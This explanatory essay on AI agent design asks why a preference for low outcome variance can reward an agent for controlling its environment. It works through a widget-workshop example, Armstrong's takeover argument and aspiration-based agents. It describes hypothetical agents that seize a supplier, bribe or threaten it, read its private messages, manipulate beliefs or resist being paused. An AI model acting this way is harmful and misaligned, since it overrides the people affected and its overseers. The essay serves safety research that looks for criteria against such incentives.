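# Lowering the variance of outcomes: an agent's own predictable actions versus control of its environment

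## Why an agent might be told to keep its outcomes predictable, and what goes wrong

An artificial agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task. Its environment is everything outside it that affects the result, such as the warehouse around a robot, the market in which a trading program buys, and the people who work alongside either. Most environments involve chance, so an agent that does the same thing every day can still get different results. Variance reduction means making those results differ less. There are good reasons to want this, since a customer who orders 15 widgets has little use for a machine that makes 30 one week and none the next. An agent can reduce variance by acting predictably, but it can also do so by controlling whatever around it causes the variation, which often includes people.

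Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions under chance. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each situation. Each step changes the quantity that the task is about, and the total is the sum of these changes over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Because chance affects what happens during an episode, a policy determines a probability distribution over totals. The mean of that distribution is the expected total, and its variance is the expected squared distance of the total from the mean.

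Suppose an agent makes widgets in a workshop, with a target of 15. The existing routine yields 15 + U widgets, where U is a shock with mean 0 and variance 9, caused by supplier deliveries that turn out better or worse than planned. Under the fixed plan, the agent follows one steady schedule, and the workshop still yields 15 + U, with variance 9. Under the lottery plan, the agent also tosses a coin to decide whether to make 3 more widgets or 3 fewer. The mean is still 15, but the coin adds 9 to the variance, raising it to 18. Under the takeover plan, the agent keeps the steady schedule and seizes control of the supplier so that U is always 0. The workshop then makes exactly 15 widgets every time, with variance 0.

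### A target in place of a maximum

People usually give an agent a task by naming a quantity for it to maximise. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses the problem with this in a 2021 blog post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. He starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising some variables will often push others to extreme values, including ones that people care about. Armstrong imagines an AI that can build widgets the conventional way, build them efficiently, invent new methods, dominate the widget industry, or take over the world and devote everything to widgets. An agent that wants as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over the world. An agent asked for 15 widgets seems to have no such reason, because ordinary production already fills the order.

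SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, builds agents around targets of this kind, which it calls aspirations. In the project's example, a system that manages the climate should be told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than to maximise some complicated function of temperature and GDP. This differs from satisficing, where an agent stops searching once it has "enough" of something but still regards more as better. An aspiration-based agent considers 16 widgets no better than 14.

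*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the formal version. The agent acts in a Markov decision process and has a set of acceptable values for the expected total instead of a reward function. The set can cover several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. Before each action, the agent works out which expected totals it can still reach, then picks an action more or less freely. If that action would pull the expected total off target, the agent mixes in a "counteracting" action that shifts the total in the opposite direction, with just enough probability to bring the expectation back. As long as the agent's model of the world is correct, the expected total provably falls within the set.

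The guarantee covers only the mean, which leaves the agent a lot of freedom. This is partly intended, because typically only a few policies reach a maximum, while very many reach an average of 15. Some of those policies are absurd. A workshop with capacity for 150 widgets could make 150 with probability one tenth and none otherwise, which would meet the target in expectation with a variance of 2,025. The lottery plan is a milder example, and the algorithm can produce plans like it, since an agent that first picks "3 more" will balance it with "3 fewer". The agent therefore needs some criterion besides the aspiration to choose among the policies that meet it.

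### Low variance as the second criterion

Dima and colleagues propose low variance of the total as one such criterion. Someone who asks for 15 widgets presumably wants about 15 this time, and a small variance serves that wish better than a correct average does. The paper classes low variance as a performance criterion, alongside the aspiration itself, and discusses safety criteria separately, though a remark near the end counts total variance among "certain safety criteria".

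Computing the variance takes some care, because it depends on everything the agent will do later. The method goes through the second moment, which is the expected square of the total. Write f for the change in the total at the present step, V(s′) for the expected further total from the next state s′, and Q(s, a) for the expected total after action a in state s. The total still to come is f plus a remainder. The square of that sum is f², plus twice f times the remainder, plus the remainder squared. Taking expectations gives the recursion, shown here for a single quantity and without the aspirations that the full version carries along:

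M(s, a) = E over s′ of [ f² + 2 f V(s′) + E over a′ of M(s′, a′) ]

Var(s, a) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

The computation starts at the end of the episode and works backwards, which requires the agent to know the policy it will follow later. The basic algorithm only samples actions as it goes, so Dima and colleagues provide a modified version that computes the full set of probabilities at each step.

The workshop example shows what the recursion adds up. Let U be +3 or −3 with equal probability, and split the day into two shifts. The first shift makes 7 + U widgets and the second makes 8. Under the fixed plan, a good delivery gives 10² + 2·10·8 + 8² = 324 and a bad one gives 4² + 2·4·8 + 8² = 144, for an average of 234. Under the lottery plan, the agent tosses its coin in the second shift and makes 11 or 5, which raises the average to 243. Under the takeover plan, the first shift always makes 7.

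| Plan | Second moment | Squared mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery plan | 243 | 225 | 18 |
| Fixed plan | 234 | 225 | 9 |
| Takeover plan | 225 | 225 | 0 |

The formula adds up the randomness from the environment, through the expectation over the next state s′, and from the agent's own choices, through the expectation over its next action a′. The agent can lower the variance by 9 either by dropping the coin toss or by seizing the supplier, and we can't tell from the resulting variance which it did.

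Dima and colleagues also mention a short-sighted version that takes less computation. The agent prefers actions that keep the expected total it aims for close to the present target. In the workshop, "3 more" and "3 fewer" each shift that expectation by 3, while the fixed plan and the takeover plan leave it at 15. The criterion therefore discourages the lottery but does not distinguish between the other two plans. It avoids favoring the takeover because it ignores the supplier's shock, so it would also not reward harmless ways of coping with a bad delivery.

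Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent can be safer if it chooses at random among adequate actions, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. A strict preference for low variance discourages this randomness, which is one reason to weigh criteria like variance softly instead of minimising them outright.

### Disordering potential

One of the safety criteria in the same paper, which Dima and colleagues call disordering potential, looks at first like a better measure of the agent's own conduct. Under this criterion, an agent should not steer the world into a state from which it could cause great disorder, whether through an internal failure or on purpose. Disorder is measured by the Shannon entropy of the future sequence of states, which is the average surprise. An outcome of probability p has a surprise of −log p, so a certain outcome has none. The disordering potential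 of a state is the entropy under whichever policy would make it largest, even if the agent does not intend to follow that policy.

Two equations define the quantity step by step. Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and T(s′) is the probability that the environment then moves to state s′:

H(s) = E over a of [ −log π(a) + H(s, a) ]

H(s, a) = E over s′ of [ −log T(s′) + H(s′) ]

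The first equation counts surprise about what the agent does, while the second counts surprise about how the environment responds, a term that is there even when the agent has no choice. Suppose the agent has only one action and the supplier's shock is +3 or −3 with equal probability. The disordering potential is then log 2, about 0.69, all of it from the supplier. If the agent permanently locks the supplier into its ordinary level of delivery, the potential drops to 0. So removing chance from the environment counts as an improvement under this criterion too.

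Keeping disordering potential low does not favour every takeover, however. The maximum over policies is H(s) = log of the sum of exp H(s, a) over all actions, so each option the agent keeps open adds to the potential. An agent that has seized the supplier and can set deliveries to either of the two old levels has a potential of log 2, the same as before the seizure. With three levels to choose from, the potential rises to log 3, about 1.10, which is worse. Keeping the potential low therefore discourages wide control over the supplier but rewards freezing it for good, which may be no better for the people who run it.

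These criteria have changed little. A slightly corrected version of the paper, from February 2025, still classes variance under performance. The project's accompanying blog sequence, which Heitzig (2024) collected as *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, covers performance and safety criteria in the third of its five posts. Heitzig published the last post, on damages from misaligned optimisation, in July 2024.

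Heitzig's more recent paper with Potham, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), has the agent softly maximise a measure of human power instead of keeping a task total steady. Power here means people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and it is greater when the outcomes of their choices are more predictable. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes counts as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. With the parameter value the paper favours, and without discounting, the first person has one bit of power and the second has none, if the tosses lead to four different outcomes. So the agent still gains by making the world more reliable, but it has to do this by making people's choices lead more reliably to their outcomes, including the choices of people at the supplier. It is doubtful that this removes the agent's incentive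 to seek control. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists possible manipulation of human beliefs and occasional refusal to be paused among the effects that may emerge, but leaves open whether these are undesirable when they raise human power overall.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's post explains why a modest target does not settle the matter. Let v be the number of widgets, and give the AI the utility function −(v − 15)². It is 0 when the AI makes exactly 15 widgets and falls away on either side, so nothing in it asks for more. Now let random events raise or lower production, and have the AI maximise the expected value:

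E[−(v − 15)²] = −E[v²] + 30 E[v] − 225

The second moment E[v²] equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Putting that in and collecting terms gives

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The last term is the squared error of the mean, and the AI can bring it to zero by doing its job in an ordinary, safe way. To do better, the AI must also reduce the variance to a level that an uncertain world would hardly ever produce by itself. Armstrong suggests that this might involve building spare capacity, controlling supply chains, and removing humans who might get in the way. He expects that most people would get in the way, since few nations would tolerate a powerful AI that limited their power. In his scenario, the order for 15 widgets therefore leads to the familiar outcome of an AI taking over the world.

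In the workshop, the lottery plan scores −18, the fixed plan −9 and the takeover plan 0. The agent would even accept some damage to the order itself to gain control, since a takeover that always produced 17 widgets would score −4, which is still higher than the agent's score for doing its job under the fixed plan.

Armstrong's AI is a maximiser and the SatisfIA agents are designed not to be, but the difference matters less here than it seems. Once an aspiration has fixed the expected total at 15, the error term is zero for every remaining policy, so choosing the policy with the lowest variance is the same as maximising Armstrong's utility function. The argument doesn't depend on that function being quadratic. Armstrong notes that any function that peaks at 15 has to curve downwards around it, more or less, and that curvature penalises spread.

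The weakest step in the argument is from an incentive to a takeover. The identity proves that the agent gains something from control. The size of that gain depends on how much variance there is to remove, which in the workshop is never more than 9. The gain has no such limit for an agent that maximises widgets without an upper bound. If the objective also counted the harm or cost of seizing a supplier, a moderate penalty could outweigh a gain of 9. Armstrong's utility function has no such term, so any reduction in variance, however small, is enough to make the agent prefer seizing the supplier.

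In the replies under the post, one reader was fairly sure that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had already made the point. Armstrong says that others made it before him, with examples such as an AI that takes over the world and builds cameras to be certain it made exactly the right number of widgets. Another reader asked why an objective should leave out variables that people care about. The answer was that nobody wants to leave them out, but nobody yet knows how to express them all in mathematics or code.

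In the most substantial reply, a commenter argues that almost any goal involves some variance reduction, because a rival AI, company or state might take over the world first. An AI able to seize power would have to take that possibility seriously, and he doubts that it could rule out a rival's takeover without taking over itself. He compares the AI's situation to being offered a button that confers absolute power. He reports that more people decline to press it than accept, then asks whether they would press it if Hitler were sitting at the same table and looking at the button.

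The reply is persuasive for maximisers, but it does not apply to every target. Leaving the supplier aside, suppose a rival has a one-in-ten chance of shutting the workshop down. An agent that only has to average 15 widgets can plan for about 16.7 and leave the rival alone. An agent with Armstrong's utility function has an expected loss of at least 22.5 (a tenth of 15²) however it runs the workshop, and can avoid that loss only by dealing with the rival. Asking for an average of 15 is therefore safer in this respect than asking for exactly 15 every time, but it also permits the lottery plan and much riskier gambles.

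A designer who wants steady results would like the agent to stop tossing the coin, and perhaps to work around a bad delivery, but not to be rewarded for controlling the supplier. The variance of the total cannot capture that preference, because a reduction counts the same whichever of these produces it. Could a different measure, or a limit on how the agent uses this one, keep the harmless ways of reducing variance and exclude the others?

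## Four ways to lower the variance of an outcome

An agent in the workshop can make its output steadier in four ways. It can stop adding randomness of its own, choose options that depend less on the supplier (avoidance), react to each delivery to cancel its effect (compensation), or change the deliveries themselves (suppression).

An agent that switches from the lottery plan to the fixed plan removes its own randomness, the coin C, and cuts the variance from 18 to 9. It can't reduce the variance further this way, because all the remaining variance comes from the supplier shock U.

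Avoidance makes the total depend less on the source of chance without changing the source itself. Under the low-exposure plan, the agent picks a product that depends on the supplier only a third as much, so the total is 15 + U/3. Dividing a quantity by 3 divides its variance by 9, which leaves a variance of 1. The agent chooses the product before any delivery arrives and doesn't need to know how a particular delivery will turn out.

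Compensation also leaves the supplier alone, but it requires the agent to see each shock and respond. The agent changes its production by −2U/3. If a bad delivery reduces the workshop's output by 3 widgets, the agent makes 2 extra, and if a good one adds 3, it makes 2 fewer. The total is 15 + U − 2U/3 = 15 + U/3, so the variance is again 1. The drawback is an uneven workload, since the agent's effort now has a variance of (2/3)² × 9 = 4.

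Suppression changes the source of chance itself, as the takeover plan does by holding U at 0.

| Plan | Total | Variance of the total | Variance of the agent's effort | Variance of the supplier shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery plan | 15 + C + U | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Fixed plan | 15 + U | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Low-exposure plan | 15 + U/3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Compensating plan | 15 + U − 2U/3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Takeover plan | 15 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

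An agent that ranks plans by outcome variance, the third column, puts the takeover plan first, which is the preference Armstrong warned about. It is also indifferent between the low-exposure plan and the compensating plan, although they require quite different actions. This is because a total of the form 15 + bU has a variance of b² times the variance of U. Avoidance and compensation reduce b, while suppression reduces the variance of U, and the outcome variance depends only on the product.

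The takeover plan's lead over the harmless plans is small here, and the agent could remove it by compensating more fully for shocks. If the agent cancels a share k of each shock, the total has variance 9(1 − k)² and the effort has variance 9k². Cancelling two thirds of each shock gives the total a variance of 1 and the effort a variance of 4. Cancelling each shock completely gives variances of 0 and 9, which matches the takeover's outcome variance without interfering with the supplier.

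However, agents can rarely cancel shocks completely. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a vendor who orders stock to meet uncertain demand. New stock arrives after a delay, so the vendor's response to a surprise comes late. A vendor who runs out also never learns how much more they could have sold, so they see only part of the shock. Both problems limit compensation, and the agent could still gain by suppressing the variance that remains.

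The design of the agent can also limit compensation. Dima and colleagues have their agent set a new target after each response from the environment. Their general scheme allows any new targets that average to the old one, but the rule they propose keeps the target at the same relative position within the range the agent can still reach. Suppose the first shift makes 7 + U widgets and the second can make anything from 0 to 16. Before the delivery, the agent can reach expected totals from 7 to 23, and its target is the midpoint, 15. After the delivery, the rule again sets the target at the midpoint, so the second shift makes 8 widgets whether the delivery was good or bad, as in the fixed plan. Making 10 widgets after a bad delivery and 6 after a good one would also give an expected total of 15, and would be the compensating plan, but the rule excludes it. If a designer adds a preference for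 low variance to this agent, the preference can only work through the other three routes.

### Splitting the variance between the agent and its environment

An obvious next step is to divide the variance into a part that the agent causes and a part that the environment causes. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, gives a way to do this. For a random quantity Y and any other random quantity X,

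Var(Y) = E[ Var(Y | X) ] + Var( E[Y | X] )

The first term is the average variance of Y that remains once X is known. The second measures how much the mean of Y varies with X. For the lottery plan, let X be the coin. After the coin lands, only the supplier shock remains, with variance 9. The mean of Y is 18 or 12 depending on the coin, so the variance of the mean is also 9. The total variance is 18, half from the agent and half from the supplier.

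The split can depend on the order in which we reveal the facts. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between the fixed plan and the low-exposure plan. The variance is then 5, the average of 9 and 1. If we reveal the coin first, the mean is 15 either way, so the coin accounts for none of the variance and the supplier for all 5. If we reveal the shock first, the mean becomes 15 + 2U/3, which has variance 4, so the supplier accounts for 4 and the coin for the remaining 1. The two sources interact, and the law alone doesn't determine which of them to attribute the interaction to.

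In a Markov decision process, the order of events settles this, because the agent acts and then the environment responds. When the agent picks its action, the expected further total moves from V(s) to Q(s, a). When the environment responds, it moves again, to f + V(s′), where f is again the change in the total at the present step. Added up over an episode, these movements make up the whole difference between the actual total and the one expected at the start. Each movement averages zero given everything that came before it, so the movements are uncorrelated and their variances add:

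Var(total) = E of the sum over steps of [ Var over a of Q(s, a) + Var over s′ of ( f + V(s′) ) ]

The first term inside the brackets comes from the agent's random choice and the second from the random next state. The formula requires the state to include anything the agent remembers and acts on, such as its current target. It gives the same number as the second-moment recursion but separates the two sources of variance.

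Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a closely related recursion by adapting a proof that Sobel published in 1982. Their version assumes that the agent always takes the same action in a given state, so it has no term for randomness in the agent's choices. Without discounting, the variance of the total reward from a state is the variance of the immediate reward, plus the variance caused by uncertainty about the next state, plus the average variance from that state onwards.

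We can check this with the two-shift workshop, where U is +3 or −3 with equal probability. Under the lottery plan, the delivery contributes 9 to the variance in the first shift, and the agent's coin contributes 9 in the second. Under the other four plans, the agent contributes 0. The environment contributes 9 under the fixed plan, 1 under both the low-exposure and compensating plans, and 0 under the takeover plan.

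The split identifies the lottery plan but isn't useful beyond that. If a designer rewards the agent only for reducing its own part of the variance, the agent has no reason to cope with bad deliveries. If the designer also rewards reductions in the environment's part, the takeover plan scores highest again.

The compensating plan gets a zero because the formula counts only the randomness that remains in the agent's action once the delivery is known. The agent always makes 10 widgets in the second shift after a bad delivery and 6 after a good one, so no randomness remains. A person who couldn't see the deliveries would find this agent harder to predict than one on the fixed plan.

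### What a bare decision process leaves out

The split fails because a decision process specifies how likely each next state is, but not why. Suppose the agent can seize the supplier only partly, which shrinks the shock to a third of its old size. The workshop then makes 16 or 14 widgets with equal probability, as it does under the low-exposure plan. If the states record only the number of widgets made, the two actions have the same next-state probabilities and the same totals, so no formula that uses only those can distinguish them. Both actions move the agent to a state with less noise ahead.

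A designer could add the deliveries to the state. The two actions would then lead to different states, because deliveries vary by 3 under the low-exposure plan and by 1 under the partial seizure. The designer would also have to specify which part of the state describes the supplier and that the agent ought to leave that part alone, since a bare decision process treats each state as a single label.

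A causal model supplies it. Such a model is a set of equations, each of which states what determines one variable, and it lets us ask what would happen if we held a variable at a chosen value. For the workshop, let a be the plan, W the background conditions that make deliveries better or worse, R the agent's own adjustment to production, and Y the total:

U = h(a, W)

R = r(a, U, C)

Y = g(a, U) + R

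Under the fixed plan, U is simply W, R is 0 and Y is 15 + U. Each of the four routes changes a different part of this system:

- An agent that drops its own randomisation removes the coin C from r.
- Avoidance makes g less sensitive to U.
- Compensation makes R respond to U in the opposite direction.
- Suppression changes h, so that U itself varies less.

Avoidance changes how the total depends on U, while suppression changes U itself. If something outside the workshop forces U to be −3 under every plan, the low-exposure and compensating plans each yield 14 widgets, and the fixed plan yields 12. The takeover plan also yields 12, because controlling the supplier does not make the workshop less dependent on deliveries. If that control failed, a bad delivery would do as much damage as before.

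Also holding R at 0 distinguishes the two plans with equal outcome variance. The low-exposure plan still yields 14, but the compensating plan falls to 12 because, without the agent's reaction, it is the same as the fixed plan. The same equations can be the starting point for measures that penalize the agent only for its own conduct.

### Exogenous and controllable variables

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, already divide the state into parts that the agent can and can't affect, mostly to make learning faster. Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone network whose operator adjusts technical settings to keep down the number of users with poor bandwidth. The number of customers, where they are and what they do all influence the result much more than a single setting does, so a learner needs many trials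 to detect the setting's effect.

Dietterich and colleagues write the state as a pair (e, x) and call x exogenous if the transition probabilities factor like this:

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | x, e, a)

The action a appears only in the second factor. The exogenous part of the state, x, can influence the rest, the endogenous part e, but neither e nor a can influence x. In the workshop, the deliveries belong in x as long as the agent cannot interfere with the supplier.

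Dietterich and colleagues then suppose that the reward is the sum of an exogenous part, which depends only on x, and a remainder. No policy can change the expected value of the exogenous part, so a policy that maximises the expected remainder also maximises the expected total reward. The learner can therefore subtract the exogenous part and work on the easier problem of maximising the remainder.

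We can't treat variance the same way, by subtracting the supplier's contribution, U, from the total and judging the agent on the remainder. The fixed plan leaves 15, with variance 0. The compensating and low-exposure plans both leave 15 − 2U/3, with variance 4. An agent that minimised the variance of the remainder would prefer the fixed plan to both, even though it gives the customer a total with variance 9 instead of 1.

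Subtraction fails for the compensating plan because the plan does not meet the paper's own condition for when subtraction helps. Removing the exogenous reward lowers the variance only if the variance of that reward exceeds −2 times its covariance with the remainder. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and is negative when they move in opposite directions.) Here the variance of U is 9 and the covariance is −6, so removing U would lower the variance only if 9 exceeded 12. Dietterich and colleagues wanted the condition to predict how many trials a learner needs, but it also identifies the cases where part of the agent's contribution offsets the environment's.

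Later work uses the word "exogenous" slightly differently. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) requires exogenous factors to be independent of the agent's actions and to have no influence on the reward. An agent can safely ignore factors that meet this definition, but the deliveries never do, since they affect the number of widgets. Wan and colleagues let exogenous states affect the reward, and point out that policies which ignore such states need not be optimal, since an agent that compensates for a delivery, for example, has to observe it.

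Wan and colleagues also prove a result that limits how informative the label is. Any decision process with finitely many states, actions and reward values can be rewritten in their form, where the exogenous part carries all the randomness and the endogenous part follows from it by a fixed rule. For example, before each step, the rewritten process could randomly draw one possible result for every combination of state and action. These draws would never depend on what the agent does, and the agent's action would then select which result takes effect.

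This is a problem for the distinction between avoidance and suppression, because changing which variable we treat as exogenous can turn any suppression into avoidance. In the workshop, we could take W as the exogenous variable instead of U. The total is then 15 + W under the fixed plan and 15 under the takeover plan, and W has the same distribution under both. Seizing the supplier now looks like choosing a product that does not depend on W.

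The causal model avoids the problem only because U represents the deliveries that a real supplier makes. A designer has to decide that the agent could wrongly change those deliveries and then give them their own equation, because the mathematics doesn't require the variable.

Even once the variables are chosen, whether one of them is exogenous depends on what the agent can do. Demand is exogenous for a vendor who can only place orders. If the vendor can also advertise or change prices, demand responds to its actions, and the factorisation fails. Customers of the phone network likewise stop being exogenous once the operator can set their tariffs. Wan and colleagues discuss an extension in which the "exogenous" state depends on the action, so the term there no longer means "outside the agent's influence".

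This matters for any safety rule that relies on an agent to find the exogenous variables. Dietterich and colleagues' method starts from a record of transitions gathered while the agent explores. It looks for the largest part of the state whose next value can be predicted from its present value almost as well without knowing the agent's action as with it. If the agent never interfered with the supplier while exploring, the deliveries will pass this test. They will fail it later if the agent discovers that it can bribe or threaten the supplier, even though the supplier has not changed. A designer who wants the agent to leave the deliveries alone therefore has to name them in advance.

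## Where the agent's own conduct ends and control of the environment begins

Compensation is the hardest of the four routes to classify. The agent leaves the source of chance alone, but it keeps intervening in whatever that chance affects. A small example from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, shows both sides of this. Let x be the distance of a cart from a mark on the floor. At each step the agent pushes the cart by u, and then a random jolt moves it by w:

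x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The jolts are independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the cart starts on the mark.

If the agent does nothing, the cart's position after 100 steps is the sum of 100 independent jolts and has variance 100. A schedule of pushes fixed in advance only shifts the mean, and random pushes increase the variance. But if the agent looks at the cart before each step and pushes it back to the mark, so that u(t) = −x(t), each push cancels the last jolt and only the newest one remains. The variance is then 1 after every step. No policy can do better, because each jolt comes after the agent has chosen its push.

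However, the pushes now vary. Each one is the opposite of the jolt before it, so it also has variance 1. An agent that can't avoid the noise around it has to vary its actions to get steady results.

### Moving the variance elsewhere

Engineers who run chemical plants describe compensation as a transfer of variability. According to Deshpande (1993), in *Process Control Education*, a good controller moves variability from the product to the controls. In his example, liquid reaches a heater at varying temperatures, and the controller varies the flow of heating fluid so that the liquid leaves at a steady temperature. The compensating plan likewise moves variability into the agent's effort, which then has a variance of 4.

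Deshpande warns against taking this too far. A controller that reduces the product's variance to the minimum tends to move the controls excessively, and the controls often have processing units of their own, which then have to handle the movement. He recommends transferring only as much variability to the controls as an acceptable product requires. In the cart example, if the agent pushes the cart only halfway back each time, the variance of the position settles at 4/3, a third more than with full correction, while the variance of the pushes falls by two thirds, to 1/3.

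Compensating for random variation can affect other people even though it doesn't change the source of the variation. If the agent makes up for bad deliveries by ordering extra parts from a second supplier, that supplier then gets unpredictable orders.

A buffer can absorb some of the variation. *When is Reducing Variability Wrong?*, in the trade publication Control Global, gives the example of a surge tank between two stages of a plant. Engineers let the tank's level rise and fall so that the flow to the next stage stays steady. An agent that minimised the variance of the level would pass the variation on to the next stage.

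### How much the agent has to do and know

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the need for varied actions a general form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He describes a game on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that answers two different disturbances with the same move always gets two different outcomes. With nine possible disturbances and three moves, each outcome can cover at most three disturbances, so at least three different outcomes must occur. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes

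V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(moves)

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. He later drops the assumption about columns to allow for surroundings that block some of the disturbances before the regulator acts. This subtracts a further term, K, from the right-hand side. A tortoise's shell provides this kind of passive protection, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch and parry each attack.

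Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001) points out that a popular version of the law, which requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, leaves out K and does not hold in general. For example, a bacterium copes with many different threats even though it can only make its random movements more or less frequent.

In the workshop, the low-exposure plan works like the shell and the compensating plan works like the fencer. Ashby's law doesn't cover suppression, because he takes the disturbances as given. When a regulator can't cope, he suggests accepting a looser standard, giving the regulator more capacity, or looking for patterns that show the disturbances are less varied than they seemed. But an agent with enough power over its surroundings could also reduce V(disturbances) itself. This may be the only way for an agent with few moves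 and no protection to keep its outcome steady, though an agent with plenty of moves and good protection may gain nothing from it.

Skill at compensating for disturbances is also a form of power, because an agent that can hold the cart on one mark can hold it on another. Ashby notes that a perfect regulator gives whoever sets its target complete control over the outcome.

The agent also has to know what it is reacting to. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure uncertainty about a system by the Shannon entropy of its state. They distinguish open-loop control, where the controller acts without looking, from closed-loop control, where it observes the system first. If ΔH is the amount by which control lowers the entropy, then

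ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

Here ΔH(open) is the largest entropy reduction possible without observing the system. The last term is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. So each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can only leave it or flip it. Flipping the switch without looking leaves its position just as uncertain. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information and flips the switch only if it is at 1, which removes the whole bit of uncertainty.

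We can apply the bound to the workshop if the supplier shock follows a bell curve. The compensating plan reduces the standard deviation of the total from 3 to 1, which lowers the entropy by log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The agent therefore has to learn at least that much about each delivery. Entropy doesn't always fall when variance does, though. If the shock is either +3 or −3, the total is 18 or 12 under the fixed plan and 16 or 14 under the compensating plan. The variance falls from 9 to 1, but the entropy is one bit in both cases.

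Touchette and Lloyd's bound covers a single action, as *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) points out. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove a related bound for control that continues indefinitely. The controller must take in information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if control stopped. For a switch that flips by itself at rate γ, keeping it at 0 with probability ρ requires at least

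(2ρ − 1) γ ln( ρ / (1 − ρ) )

units of information per unit of time. (The units are nats, each about 1.44 bits.) If γ is 1, keeping the switch at 0 for 70% of the time takes at least 0.34, and 99% takes at least 4.5, about thirteen times as much. The bound is proportional to γ, so an agent that could make the switch flip half as often would halve it.

Leighton and colleagues also find that the controller that needs the least information sometimes flips the switch to the wrong side. So when information is scarce, the best way to keep an outcome steady can include some randomness in the agent's own actions.

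These bounds suggest two incentives that the variance of the total doesn't show. An agent that compensates for shocks has a reason to learn more about them, perhaps by reading the supplier's private messages. If it can't learn enough, it can use force instead. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller able to push both positions of the switch to 0 would need no information at all. Similarly, an agent that locks the supplier into its ordinary level of delivery doesn't need to know how any particular delivery would have turned out. Many actions of this kind are harmless, such as a carpenter sawing every plank to the same length without knowing how long each one was.

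### Everyday cases and the agent's physical boundary

Control engineers have had little reason to separate regulating a system from changing it. Bitmead's *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) opens with the control theorist Karl Åström's remark that "the cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given", where the plant is the system being controlled. Bitmead uses the remark mainly to defend modelling a plant before designing its controller, but he also counts the choice and placement of sensors and actuators as part of control design. Engineers normally have the owner's permission to alter a plant, whereas an agent may not have permission to alter its surroundings.

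*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with an agent in a landscape that contains a tree, a goat and changing weather. If the agent only wants its next observation to be predictable, it can go somewhere quiet. If it wants to be certain about the state of the world, it has to find the goat. If it also wants that state to stay the same, it builds a fence around the goat and then a house against the weather. The same objective motivates both, but the fence is suppression, because it changes how the goat moves, while the house is closer to avoidance, because it leaves the weather outside unchanged.

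The equation for steering the cart also fits the goat. Let x be the goat's distance from a post, w its wandering, and u the agent's pull on a rope. Hauling the goat back after every step then counts as compensation. The equation doesn't show whether x is the agent's to control.

A simple rule would draw the line at the agent's physical boundary, letting it steady its own body or program but nothing outside. This would allow the agent to drop the coin toss in the lottery plan and would rule out a takeover, but it would also rule out nearly everything useful, including umbrellas, stockrooms and thermostats. A looser rule would allow a little influence on the outside world, but the limit is hard to specify. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on AI systems designed to avoid side effects, points out that every act has some tiny effect on everything in its future, since even moving a thumb changes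 its gravitational pull on other things.

Physical contact doesn't separate an agent's own conduct from control of its environment. An agent could take over a supplier by sending emails, without touching anything, while a plumber has to take hold of a pipe to fix it. For a program running on rented computers, it isn't clear where the physical boundary would be.

Three other tests look more promising. A designer could ask whether the source of chance keeps the same distribution, whether the people affected agree, or whether the change can be reversed. The table applies each test to ordinary cases and to the takeover plan.

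| Case | Same distribution? | Do those affected agree? | Reversible? | Usually acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying an umbrella | Yes | It affects nobody else | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping spare stock | Yes | Usually, but not in a shortage | Yes | Yes |
| Running a thermostat | Weather yes, room no | If the people in the room do | Yes | Yes |
| Fencing in a goat | No | The goat can't | Yes | Depends whose goat it is |
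| Repairing a leaking pipe | No | If the owner does | In principle | Yes |
| Asking a supplier to commit to a date | No | Yes, if it is free to refuse | When the agreement ends | Yes |
| Replacing the supplier | Depends on the variable | The old supplier may not | Not if it closes | Yes |
| Takeover plan | No | No | Perhaps | No |

### Whether the source of chance changes

The distribution test follows from the definition of suppression. It sorts the workshop plans correctly, since only the takeover plan changes the distribution of U. It also gets the simplest everyday cases right, because an umbrella doesn't change how often it rains and spare stock doesn't by itself change how deliveries vary.

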